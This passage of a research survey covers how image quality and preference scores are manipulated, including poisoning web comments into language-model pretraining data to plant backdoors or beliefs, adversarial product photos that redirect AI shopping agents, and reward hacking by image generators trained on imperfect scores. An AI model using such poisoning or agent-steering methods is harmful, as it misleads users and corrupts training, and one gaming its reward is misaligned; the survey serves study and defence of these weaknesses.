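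These results provide little evidence about quality filters, because none of the three detectors measures beauty or technical quality. Only VDC, which uses a multimodal language model to check whether the picture and caption agree, resembles a CLIP-score threshold. A QR-like patch might lower an aesthetic score slightly, and a phrase about bananas in an unrelated caption should lower the CLIP score, so an attacker might need to inflate both. Detectors are also still changing. *TraceGuard* (2026), for example, compares how different features rank the same pairs.

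### What text studies add

Image studies rarely measure what share of planted material gets through a whole pipeline. A text study from July 2026 does. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether comments posted on other people's web pages could reach the training data of a language model. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

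P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the open tools used to build Dolma 3, a large text dataset.

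| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | 28.8% |
| Language filter keeps the page | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier keeps the page | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives 0.13%. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever the size of its training set. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which is feasible with automated commenting.

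Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. In the share formula, r/k is therefore about 0.76, so filtering slightly reduces the poison's share of the dataset. The filters mostly evaluate the page around a comment, so the attacker benefits from someone else's good writing. An image gets no such benefit, because an aesthetic predictor scores the picture itself. But the attacker controls the predictor's entire input, and inflating the score could push r/k far above 1.

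Whether an unwanted image gets into a dataset depends on how it is placed online as well as on the filter. The same analysis ruled out poisoning through automated advertising, because a page's stored code contains only an empty slot that a script fills in later. For the same reason, image ads should be missing from a dataset if its developers collect links from that stored code.

Rewriting data before training can also remove poisons. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages, which destroyed crude poisons, such as strings of nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Recaptioning is a close equivalent for images, and HiDream.ai applies it to every image that passes its filters. New captions would remove the planted banana phrases in BadCLIP++, but might not remove a logo's influence, because the logo is in the pixels.

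To test the third step, Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing small amounts of planted text, such as claims that Boeing is better than Airbus. The largest model favored the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time when trained on clean data and 71.2% when 0.01% of the training text was poisoned. Instruction tuning, which later turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the effect. The poisoned model's rate fell to 54.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model after the same tuning.

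The 0.13% counts documents, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.01%. A planted comment averages 37.5 words. If the surrounding page had 1,000 words, poisoning 0.13% of documents would poison about 0.005% of the text. That is within the range the researchers tested, but the estimate assumes that the attacker tries every page. It also comes from a single pipeline, and the real sites may block automated comments in ways that an archived copy doesn't reveal.

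Strict quality selection isn't a reliable safeguard for text either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that poisoned examples can survive it and still make a language model less safe.

No published test for images appears to cover the whole chain, in which inflated scores get poisoned pictures through a quality filter and the resulting dataset changes a model. The study by Jang and colleagues comes closest, but it neither inflates scores nor runs a filter. The separate results may not hold in combination, because a perturbation that raises an aesthetic score could blur a logo or weaken a trigger, and resizing before the filter could remove the perturbation. A convincing test would send the same poisoned pictures through the same filter with and without inflated scores, then train a model on each resulting dataset.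 It would also directly measure r, the least certain number in the LAION example.

### Inflating the value of data for sale

Some buyers and data markets pay according to a valuation, an estimate of how much each example contributes to a trained model. A dishonest seller may therefore inflate the valuation to earn more, without caring how the images affect the model. Developers also use these estimates to choose training data, so an inflated valuation, like an inflated quality score, can get unwanted images into a dataset.

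Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied an evaluator who colludes with the sellers. The evaluator trains a model on everyone's images and ranks the images by influence, an estimate of how much each one affects the model's errors on a test set. An auditor who queried the results could notice that a false ranking doesn't fit the model, so the evaluator instead trains a slightly different model for which the desired ranking is correct.

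The evaluator starts from the honest model and adjusts its parameters, within a fixed distance, to increase the influence of the chosen image and reduce the influence of the images ranked above it. Yadav and colleagues tried this on 50 randomly chosen images from each of three datasets. They moved 64% of the images to first place on CIFAR-10, 88% on a dataset of pets and 74% on Caltech-101, while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. Giving the chosen image more weight in ordinary training never achieved this.

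The images did not change, so inspecting them would reveal nothing. However, the models were simple linear classifiers on top of fixed image features, and even for these, Yadav and colleagues prove that some examples can't move up the ranking whatever model the evaluator trains.

Sellers can also act alone. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, looked at valuations that reward examples a model has to memorise:

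memorisation = P(correct label if the example is in training) − P(correct label if it is not)

If a classifier labels a picture correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.80. Rare but useful pictures and strange ones both get high scores. Calculating the score exactly requires thousands of trained models, so evaluators use approximations that need less computation.

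The researchers' main attack treats a picture as a grid of numbers and replaces it with its pseudoinverse, which exists even when the grid has no true inverse. Inverting magnifies small differences. For example, 0.01 and 0.02 are almost equal, but their inverses are 100 and 50. The resulting picture is unlike anything else in the dataset, and a model can learn its label only by memorising it. The seller doesn't need to know the buyer's valuation method or what the other sellers' data looks like.

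Do and colleagues found that the attack worked on several image classification datasets and against several of the approximations. They also proved that such examples always exist for an accurate training method unless it limits how much any single example can affect the result. But a picture inverted in this way should look wrong to a person, and a no-reference quality model might reject it. A buyer who checks both quality and valuation would at least force the seller to find images that score well on both.

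## Moving images and products up a ranking

An image only has to meet a threshold score to enter most filtered datasets, but to move up a ranking it has to outscore the images above it. How much a higher score helps therefore depends on the competitors' scores. For example, if a shop sorts five listings by a photo-quality score out of 10, a manipulator who adds 0.5 points to one photo moves it past only the listings that lead it by less than 0.5 points.

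| Listing | Score | Place | Score with 0.5 added | New place if only this listing gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 1 | 7.5 | 1 |
| B | 6.8 | 2 | 7.3 | 1 |
| C | 6.7 | 3 | 7.2 | 1 |
| D | 5.5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4 |
| E | 4.0 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

C moves from third place to first. D doesn't move up, because the nearest competitor is 1.2 points ahead. If all five sellers add 0.5 points, the order stays the same. If everyone except A adds 0.5 points, A falls to third place, so honest sellers have a reason to inflate their scores too.

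An item moves up one place for each competitor whose score lies between its old score and its new one. In the LAION collection, an image that rises from 6 to 6.25 passes about 9 million others, and rising another quarter of a point to 6.5 moves it past 2.4 million more. About 625,000 images would still rank above it, so neither increase would put it on the first page of results.

### A second ranking signal

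Most rankings combine several signals. Suppose the shop also scores how relevant each listing is to the shopper's search and gives the photo a weight w:

total = w · photo score + (1 − w) · relevance

If the photo score has weight w in the total, raising it by Δ points raises the total by only wΔ. To overtake an item that leads by G points in the total, a manipulator must raise the photo score by more than G/w.

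| Listing | Photo score | Relevance | Total with w = 0.5 | Total with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 8 | 7.50 | 7.80 |
| B | 6.8 | 9 | 7.90 | 8.56 |
| C | 6.7 | 6 | 6.35 | 6.14 |
| D | 5.5 | 9 | 7.25 | 8.30 |
| E | 4.0 | 7 | 5.50 | 6.40 |

With equal weights, C needs more than 3.1 extra photo points to reach the top. With w = 0.2, it would need more than 12.1, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. Even a perfect photo would lift C past only E.

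A low weight gives much less protection against D, which is as relevant as B. D needs just over 1.3 extra photo points to take first place under either weighting, because it only has to beat B's photo. The protection also depends on the photo score having a maximum. FPR's scores rose by more than 2.5 times their normal range in the AAAI benchmark, and a gain that large could outweigh other signals even at a low weight.

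### Reversing the order of a whole set

Attacks that push every score upwards often leave the order largely intact. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Score Changes*, designed an attack on the order itself. It requires white-box access and control of every image in the set, and it has two stages:

1. Choose a target score for each image, so that the new order runs against the old one.
2. Alter each image separately, using repeated gradient steps, to bring its score as close as possible to the target.

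The first stage looks for the target scores s* that minimise

ρ(s*, s) − λ₁ · Var(s*) − λ₂ · MSE(s*, s)

Here s stands for the original scores, ρ is Spearman's coefficient, Var is the variance of the targets, MSE is the average squared score change, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Because ranks change in jumps, they have no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced them with a smooth approximation.

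The variance term spreads the targets out, so small errors in the second stage don't restore the old order. Suppose three images score 3, 2 and 1, and the attacker aims for 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01. If the altered images score 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, each is within 0.03 points of its target, but the order is the same as before. With targets of 0, 3.99 and 5.01, errors of up to about half a point wouldn't restore the old order.

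Yang and colleagues attacked four models on 232 photographs from CLIVE:

| Model | Rank correlation with people's ratings: original | Rank correlation: attacked | Average score change | Average change in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.87 | −0.72 | 67.5 | 110 |
| HyperIQA | 0.88 | −0.49 | 58.3 | 106 |
| MANIQA | 0.83 | −0.44 | 29.8 | 110 |
| LIQE | 0.87 | −0.53 | 75.0 | 112 |

Reordering 232 images can move them by at most 116 places on average, so the attack disrupted the ranking almost as much as possible. It changed MANIQA's scores less than half as much as DBCNN's, but moved images just as far in MANIQA's ranking. Korhonen and You's method changed DBCNN's scores by 10.1 points but moved images in its ranking by only 17 places.

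An individual seller can't use this attack, because it involves altering competitors' pictures too. It would suit someone who controls a whole collection, such as a data vendor or a dataset's host. Yang and colleagues could also steer the correlation between the old and new scores towards a chosen value, so an attacker could change the order slightly instead of reversing it.

### Services that rank by image quality

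Microsoft has been unusually open about Bing's use of image quality. In August 2013, Shum and Merchant wrote in *A Behind the Scenes Look at How Bing is Improving*, "Relevance being equal, Bing prefers high quality images to low quality images." Under that rule, a better photo can change the order of equally relevant results, such as B and D above, but it can't make up for irrelevance. In April 2014, Pedersen and Wang named some of the signals in *Assessing Image Quality*, including the main object's size and position, its colour contrast with the background and whether faces are recognisable.

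In September 2021, Bing described the third version of its aesthetic model and reported a click-through rate 36% higher than the second version's. Bing trained the new model to consider an image's original size and to give the larger of two otherwise identical images a higher score. This suggests that people could cheat simply by enlarging a picture, which adds pixels but no detail. Bing didn't say how well the model resists this.

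Edwards (2018) wrote in *Making visual content more useful in Search* that Google had reworked its image search to favour results with both great images and great page content, and to give more weight to a page's authority. In its guidance for website owners, as of July 2026, Google says that sharp pictures attract more clicks, but it doesn't name image quality as a ranking signal.

Several marketplaces tell sellers that photos affect where listings appear. Airbnb (2022) told hosts that photos help determine a listing's quality, which heavily influences its place in search results. In September 2026, Airbnb's *How search results work* still included photos and videos in the quality assessment, alongside reviews and other factors. In May 2026, Etsy listed a clear, well-lit, high-resolution main photo among its requirements for a chance at priority placement. An undated eBay guide for sellers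 in Singapore includes photo quality among the factors in the site's default ranking. These companies don't explain whether they use a model to score visual appeal or only check basics such as resolution.

The review site Yelp used image quality scores to choose restaurants' cover photos. *Finding Beautiful Yelp Photos Using Deep Learning* (Alex M., 2016) explains that Yelp trained a network to distinguish photos taken with professional-style cameras from other photos. A photo's score was the network's estimated probability that the photo was high quality. Logos scored too high, although users had little interest in them, so Yelp added a second model to push them down. Yelp also downgraded very small pictures, because the network shrank every photo to 227 × 227 pixels before scoring it, so the score didn't reflect its original size.

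None of these companies reports that anyone has used altered pictures to inflate a quality score. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a faint perturbation is easy to miss and a company has little reason to publicise one. Google does warn website owners that a related trick, stuffing alt text with keywords, may make a site look like spam.

### Attacks on recommenders that use product photos

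Experiments on product recommenders provide direct evidence of how many places a product can gain in a ranking when its photo is manipulated. A recommender's score predicts what a particular shopper will like rather than image quality, but a seller can manipulate it through the photo in much the same way.

A typical system passes each photo through a public image-recognition network, which produces a feature vector of, say, 2,048 numbers. The recommender then learns how to combine those numbers with people's purchase histories. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, split the calculation at this point:

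∂s/∂p = (∂s/∂f) · (∂f/∂p)

Here s is the recommender's score, p is the pixels and f is the feature vector. An attacker can calculate the second factor using the public network. Only the first factor is unknown, and it has 2,048 numbers, far fewer than the pixel values in a typical photo.

To estimate the unknowns, the attacker uploads slightly altered copies of the product photo and notes how the score changes. Each copy supplies one equation. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, many solutions fit, and the attacker picks the one with the smallest overall size.

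This shortcut works better than a full set of equations. With 64 copies per step, eight steps (512 uploads) got a product into the top 20 about half the time. With 2,048 copies per step, the attack failed, apparently because the estimate fitted those copies too closely.

Many shops show an item's position but not its score. Cohen and colleagues approximated the score of the item at position r in a catalogue of N items as 1 − r/N. The attacker opens an account with the same purchase history as a target shopper to see what that shopper would see.

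The researchers tested the attack on VBPR, an early and influential recommender, using 100 randomly chosen shopper-product pairs from Amazon product data. The table shows how often the product entered the shopper's top 20 after 640 uploads, or after 640 steps with full access.

| What the attacker knows | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91% | 60% |
| Exact scores | 58% | 27% |
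| The full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Only the top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

The last figure for electronics, 50%, is odd because an attacker with less information did better. On a second recommender, the corresponding result was 20%, compared with 29% for the full ranking, so the 50% may be specific to VBPR on this dataset.

The attack worked on both clothing and electronics, even though photos improved VBPR's accuracy by 23% for clothing and only 2% for electronics. How much a signal improves accuracy on unmanipulated photos doesn't limit how much a manipulated photo can change that signal's value. VBPR adds a visual score to a score based on purchases, with no obvious equivalent of the ten-point cap that stopped listing C.

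Cohen and colleagues also tried two simpler tricks. One replaced the product's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, and the other blended a little of that photo into the original. Both moved products up by thousands of places on average but almost never into the top 20. The clothing catalogue had 455,412 items, so a product could gain thousands of places without any shopper noticing.

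Raising a product's rank for the general population is harder than raising it for one shopper. When the attacker targeted the general population and saw only the top 1% of the ranking, the product reached the top 20 for around 1.6% of users, which would be about 2,000 of the 127,055 people in the clothing data. The changes to the image were sometimes visible. After 20 steps the average SSIM was 0.942, and beyond that point noise began to show in the plain white backgrounds common in product photos.

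Later attacks often change a product's photo so that the image network represents it much like photos of popular items. *Band Together* (2026) lists several of these attacks, along with attacks on product descriptions. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) also uses data on users' interactions with products to determine how to change the photo.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent, an AI system that browses and buys for someone, may purchase only one product, in which case ranking second earns the seller nothing.

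*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) considers an attacker selling a cheap watch against better competitors. The researchers altered the watch's photo to match the embedding of a Rolex Submariner, which costs about $10,000, and every model they tested switched its recommendation to the cheap watch. They did the same with a candy watch and an Apple Watch in a test on agents that use a web browser. The attack makes the model mistake one product for another, rather than inflating a quality score.

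The attacker in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) changes a listing's photo and description together, and sees only the agent's final responses. The new description must not contain false information, so a marketplace that checks listings for accuracy might accept it.

Other tests give the attacker more help than a real seller would have. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) uses a mock shop that displays five products at a time, and the attacker has white-box access to four open models. The shop omits prices so that the agents don't simply choose the cheapest item. This isolates the photo's effect but probably overstates how much the photo would matter in a shop where the agent can compare prices.

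In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a merchant alters a product photo to make an agent buy an item that doesn't meet the shopper's requirements, such as a price limit. The merchant computes the change on open models, without seeing inside the agent's own model, but needs to know where the product will appear on the screen. The researchers therefore present the results as a controlled benchmark and don't claim that the attack would work in any live shop.

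### VMAF and the contest between video codecs

Video compression is a better-documented case of developers tuning their products to a score. A codec compresses video, and developers compete to preserve the most quality at a given bitrate, the number of bits per second. Tests with viewers are slow and expensive, so codec comparisons rely heavily on full-reference metrics.

VMAF, which Netflix developed with the University of Southern California, is one of the most popular video quality metrics. It measures how much visual information and detail survive compression, and how much neighbouring frames differ, then combines these measurements using a model trained on viewers' ratings. Its scores match people's ratings well on ordinary compressed video. But VMAF tends to rise when contrast increases, so a developer can raise a codec's score by adding a contrast filter before compression, even if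 the codec is no better.

The higher score can then make a codec look more efficient, because codecs are often compared by how many bits they need to reach a given score. Anyone who looked only at VMAF would credit the codec with savings that came from preprocessing. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) cites work on an encoder for AV1, a widely used video format. Preprocessing reduced the bitrate needed for the same VMAF score by 37.91%, while optimising the compression alone saved 4.69%.

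Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues had demonstrated the weakness on four videos in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019). They searched for filter settings that would raise VMAF while leaving SSIM almost unchanged. On a time-lapse of a bay, one setting raised VMAF from 68 to 74 and lowered SSIM from 0.88 to 0.86. The original and filtered frames looked much alike.

Siniukov and colleagues extended the search to 618 videos and more kinds of filter, using a genetic algorithm to find good settings. The most effective filter was CLAHE, which increases contrast separately in different parts of the frame. Its median gain was 50.2%, and its largest was 218.8%. An exact copy of a video scores about 100, so the video with the largest gain scored roughly 320. The gains mostly persisted after compression and tended to be larger at high bitrates.

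The researchers asked 114 people to compare pairs of versions of six videos to find out whether the filters also made them look better. Viewers preferred the unfiltered original in 58.3% of the comparisons that included it, although the filters had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. Siniukov and colleagues interpret this as little visible difference, but it also suggests a mild preference for the original. In most cases where VMAF rose by more than 50 points, the picture became worse.

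Viewers in the study gave their highest ratings to Drago's tone mapping, a filter that redistributes brightness, so its higher VMAF scores may partly reflect a real improvement. But a codec comparison is supposed to measure how faithfully a codec preserves the original, and a picture can look better without being more faithful.

Netflix responded to the early findings with VMAF NEG, short for "no enhancement gain". Netflix recommends NEG for comparing codecs and the standard version for judging compression and enhancement together. NEG reduced the problem, but a combination of sharpening and brightness correction still raised NEG scores by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%. The gain exceeded 5% for 15 of 22 videos, a difference that could change the ranking of closely matched codecs.

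The organisers of Moscow State University's annual codec comparison kept the older SSIM as their main metric, although many readers had asked them to adopt newer metrics such as VMAF. Zvezdakova and colleagues give VMAF's unresolved problems as the reason. Meanwhile, the AV1 encoder's developers added an openly documented option for tuning video to VMAF. This option gives an entrant an advantage in any contest that VMAF decides, though using it isn't cheating in itself.

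The same trick works on still images. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained small neural networks to alter pictures before JPEG compression, each to improve the score on one metric. They then asked 531 people to choose between compressed versions of the altered and unaltered pictures.

| Metric | Altered image preferred by the metric | Altered image preferred by people |
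|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

The disagreement was greatest for VIF, a component of VMAF. The alteration network ran at up to 11 full-HD frames per second on a graphics card, so a developer could build it into an encoder without slowing compression much.

### Lowering a score to hide a photo

Some people want their pictures to rank lower, because a good holiday photo can attract unwanted attention through image search or end up in an advertisement or a training set. *Exploring quality camouflage for social images* (2020) gives these concerns as the reason for a contest at MediaEval, the benchmarking workshop where Linardos and colleagues had competed the year before.

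MediaEval's *Pixel Privacy* (2020) gave participants a set of photos and white-box access to a quality model, trained on KonIQ-10k, that correctly classified the photos as good. Participants had to alter the photos so that the model classified at least half of them as poor after light JPEG compression, without making them less attractive to people. A jury then judged the appeal of the entries that succeeded.

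Zhao (2020), in *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, used gradients to adjust a colour curve. The curve changes pixels of similar colour in similar ways, which avoids the grainy noise of a normal perturbation. All five entries met the target, reducing the model's accuracy on 550 photos to between 22.55% and 47.45%.

The photos looked worse, though. For each of 20 photos, seven people picked the three most appealing versions from 13 qualifying entries. An average entry would have received about 32 of the 420 votes, but Zhao's received between 2 and 7. Some photos had garish colours, so part of the fall in their scores may have been justified. Zhao suggests that quality models respond mainly to fine detail, which would make smooth colour changes an inefficient way to manipulate their scores.

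The contest didn't test whether a camouflaged photo would disappear from a real search engine or dataset. The camouflage might fail on a service that uses a different scorer, because many perturbations transfer poorly. A search engine might also still show a low-scoring photo if it were relevant enough.

The same method could demote a rival's picture. In the five-listing example, taking 0.5 points from A would drop it from first place to third. Murray and Gordo found it easier to lower their model's ratings than to raise them, and the attacks in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* include sabotaging a competitor's product. But demoting one rival moves the attacker's listing up by at most one place, while raising the listing's own score can move it past many competitors.

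The attacker also needs a way to alter the rival's photo, which marketplaces normally prevent. On a site like Yelp, where users upload photos of businesses, the attacker could instead post an unflattering picture of a rival restaurant and inflate the picture's quality score, hoping it becomes the cover photo.

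## Inflated scores without an attacker

Scores can become inflated even when everyone is honest. Keeping the highest-scoring images, or training a generator to earn higher scores, favors overrated images over underrated ones.

### Why the top of a ranking contains overrated images

Suppose a scorer is right on average but makes an error on each image:

score = true quality + error

True quality here means the average rating a large group of people would give. The table shows the scores of nine invented images, one for each combination of three quality levels and three errors.

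| True quality | Error of −1 | No error | Error of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The errors average zero across all nine images. A filter that keeps the top three selects the images that scored 7, 6 and 6, which have an average score of 6.33 but an average quality of 5.67. It also drops an image of quality 6 that had a negative error and keeps one of quality 5 that had a positive error.

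If quality and error are independent and both roughly follow a bell curve, then

expected error = (score − average score) · error variance / (quality variance + error variance)

In the example, the two variances are equal, so error accounts for half of the top three's 1.33-point lead. In general, if scores and true quality have a correlation of r, error accounts for 1 − r² of the lead. That share is about 15% at 0.92, the best result on KonIQ's own photographs, and about 31% at 0.83, the result on another group's photographs. These shares are approximate because the KonIQ figures are rank correlations.

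Rare but large errors matter more, because a strict filter concentrates them just as it can concentrate poisoned images. If one in 10,000 of the images that LAION scored had some feature that lifted its score above 6.5 regardless of its quality, those 237,000 images would make up 38% of all images scoring 6.5 or more. Raising the threshold can therefore make a dataset worse if badly overrated images are more common than excellent ones.

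### Optimising a generator's output

A filter can only select images whose scoring errors are already in the pool, but a developer who optimises a generator's output for a score can create new errors. The score's gradient is the gradient of true quality plus the gradient of the scoring error. Once the images are about as good as the generator can make them, the quality gradient is close to zero, and further optimisation mostly increases the error. The calculation resembles a white-box attack without a perturbation budget, so it can change an image's colours, subject and composition.

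Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, measured this with FLUX, an open image generator. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which it builds each picture to raise the LAION aesthetic score. They then checked the pictures with ImageReward and HPSv2, two models of human preference not used in the optimisation.

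| Optimisation | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
| 100 steps | 6.39 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| 500 steps | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| 500 steps with a penalty | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.293 |

Without a penalty, the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. The first 100 steps brought 19% of the aesthetic gain but 89% of the fall in ImageReward, so stopping early, a common precaution, would have helped little here.

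The penalty keeps the noise looking random. FLUX is designed for noise values drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and unusual noise can produce unnatural pictures. Hwang and colleagues penalise noise whose average or spread is wrong. They also shuffle the values and penalise any departure from the even mix of frequencies in pure noise. Simpler penalties worked less well, and one that checked only the average and spread left ImageReward at 0.42.

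The full penalty prevented the damage but probably not the inflation. The aesthetic score rose by almost 2.5 points, while the other two scores stayed about level and so provide no evidence that the pictures improved. Those two scores also measure how well a picture fits its prompt, so they may not have reflected a real gain in beauty. Only human ratings could show whether there was one.

The choice of score matters as well. When the researchers optimised PickScore, another preference model, ImageReward and HPSv2 rose slightly even without a penalty.

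### How the reward shapes the images

Developers more often change the generator itself through reinforcement learning. The generator makes several images for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce images like the high-scoring ones. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) compared different rewards on Janus-Pro, an open image generator.

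For aesthetics and preference, they used HPS, a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between images. HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the images matched their prompts less well and became vivid and oversaturated. Shortly after 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse.

The researchers tried two rewards for prompt alignment, one from the object detector Grounding DINO and one from a multimodal language model trained to judge how well an image matches its prompt. Both produced simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Alignment scores rose, while aesthetic, preference and technical quality scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the images still looked oversaturated.

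Every reward also let through structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean and one faulty image for the same prompt. The table shows how often each scorer scored the clean image higher, with ties counted as half.

| Scorer | What it measures | Accuracy |
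|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Technical quality | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Aesthetic appeal | 0.42 |
| HPS | Human preference | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Match with the prompt | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of objects | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | Visible faults | 0.80 |

The LAION predictor and MANIQA did worse than the 0.50 that guessing would give, although Antsiferova and colleagues recommended MANIQA as one of the models safer against attack. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs, presumably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket.

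The researchers' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as an additional reward. An automatic procedure improved the question's wording using about 200 example images. The next table shows the effect of ArtifactReward on the larger Janus-Pro model, as rated by GPT-4o.

| Training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic appeal |
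|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more appealing but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but removed most of the aesthetic gain. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, HPS alone improved all three ratings, so training on an imperfect reward doesn't always make images worse overall. GPT-4o's ratings are also imperfect quality scores, so they can't fully replace human judgements.

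### Limits on the reward

A generator may also produce images with inflated scores because it is trained to reach the same high score for every prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that the highest score an image can reach without inflation varies between prompts. If a good picture for one prompt can score at most 0.7 and the target is 0.9, the generator can reach the target only through errors in the scoring.

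They first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP scores alone. After 200 steps, the CLIP score was up 3.4% and two measures of human preference had barely moved. After 400 steps, it was up 7.27%, but the preference measures had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%. Unlike in the FLUX experiment, stopping early would have avoided most of the harm.

Their remedy sets a separate target for each prompt. The generator makes 50 images, several reward models score them, and training aims for the scores of the images that no other image beats overall. GPT-4o checks for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, training drops the reward being hacked and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

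Averages can hide images that get worse, so Ba and colleagues also counted the images that improved on all four reward models. Their method improved 17.1% of images on all four, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative. Training on CLIP alone improved 8.1% of images on all four scores and made 9.1% worse on all four. Human annotators preferred their method's images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons.

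Other teams replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of specific questions about the image. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, have a language model explain people's choices in 256 pairs of images and turn the explanations into reusable rules. A statistical procedure then keeps the most useful rules and gives each one a weight. An image's reward is

reward = Σ weight · P("Yes", the image satisfies the rule)

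The researchers compared the rubric with HPSv3, a newer preference model. For a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. On short prompts in one benchmark, UniGenBench++, training on HPSv3 lowered the generator's result from 61.0 to 58.8, while training on the rubric raised it to 62.7. On another benchmark, HPSv3 raised the result from 65.3 to 68.8, and the rubric raised it to 71.6. When 30 people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, they picked the rubric version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

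Ban, Hsu and colleagues applied similar ideas to stronger generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026). They trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare AI outputs. When they optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev for the preference model's score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

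The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's images to the original's. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints, so it doesn't reflect any decline after that checkpoint.

| Reward for FLUX.2-dev | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and rubrics | 64.2% |
| Preference, rubrics and extra reward for avoiding known faults | 52.6% |
| Preference, rubrics and a veto for known faults | 63.5% |

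The rubrics measure whether the image contains what the prompt specified and, for prompts that call for strict adherence, whether it contains anything else. The known faults were garbled text and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. The researchers found them by examining 205 failures of the version trained with rubrics.

The veto applies to z, the preference score relative to the average. If a detector finds a known fault, the veto replaces a positive z with zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. For example, an image with garbled text gets 0 if its z was 1.2, but keeps its z if it was −0.5. Passing the detector's check never adds to z, so the detector doesn't become another score for a generator to exploit.

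The veto worked much better than an extra reward, but it didn't improve on the rubrics alone. Averaging the parameters of the generators trained with and without the veto raised the win rate to 66.0%. In blind comparisons by Arena's users, this combined model's rating was 69 points higher than the original's, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. These comparisons are the most direct evidence of a real improvement because people rather than models made the choices.

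Ban and colleagues repeated the experiment on Ideogram 4, which started with a higher Arena rating. Training on preference alone produced a win rate of only 26.6%, and adding rubrics raised it to 55.3%. One possible reason is that a better generator has less room for real improvement, so error accounts for more of any further rise in score.

### Captions printed in the image

Ordinary web images can get inflated CLIP scores without anyone intending it. CLIP learned to recognize text in images, so printed words move an image's embedding towards the embedding of a caption with the same words. A book cover captioned with its title can score very highly even if it shows little of what the title describes.

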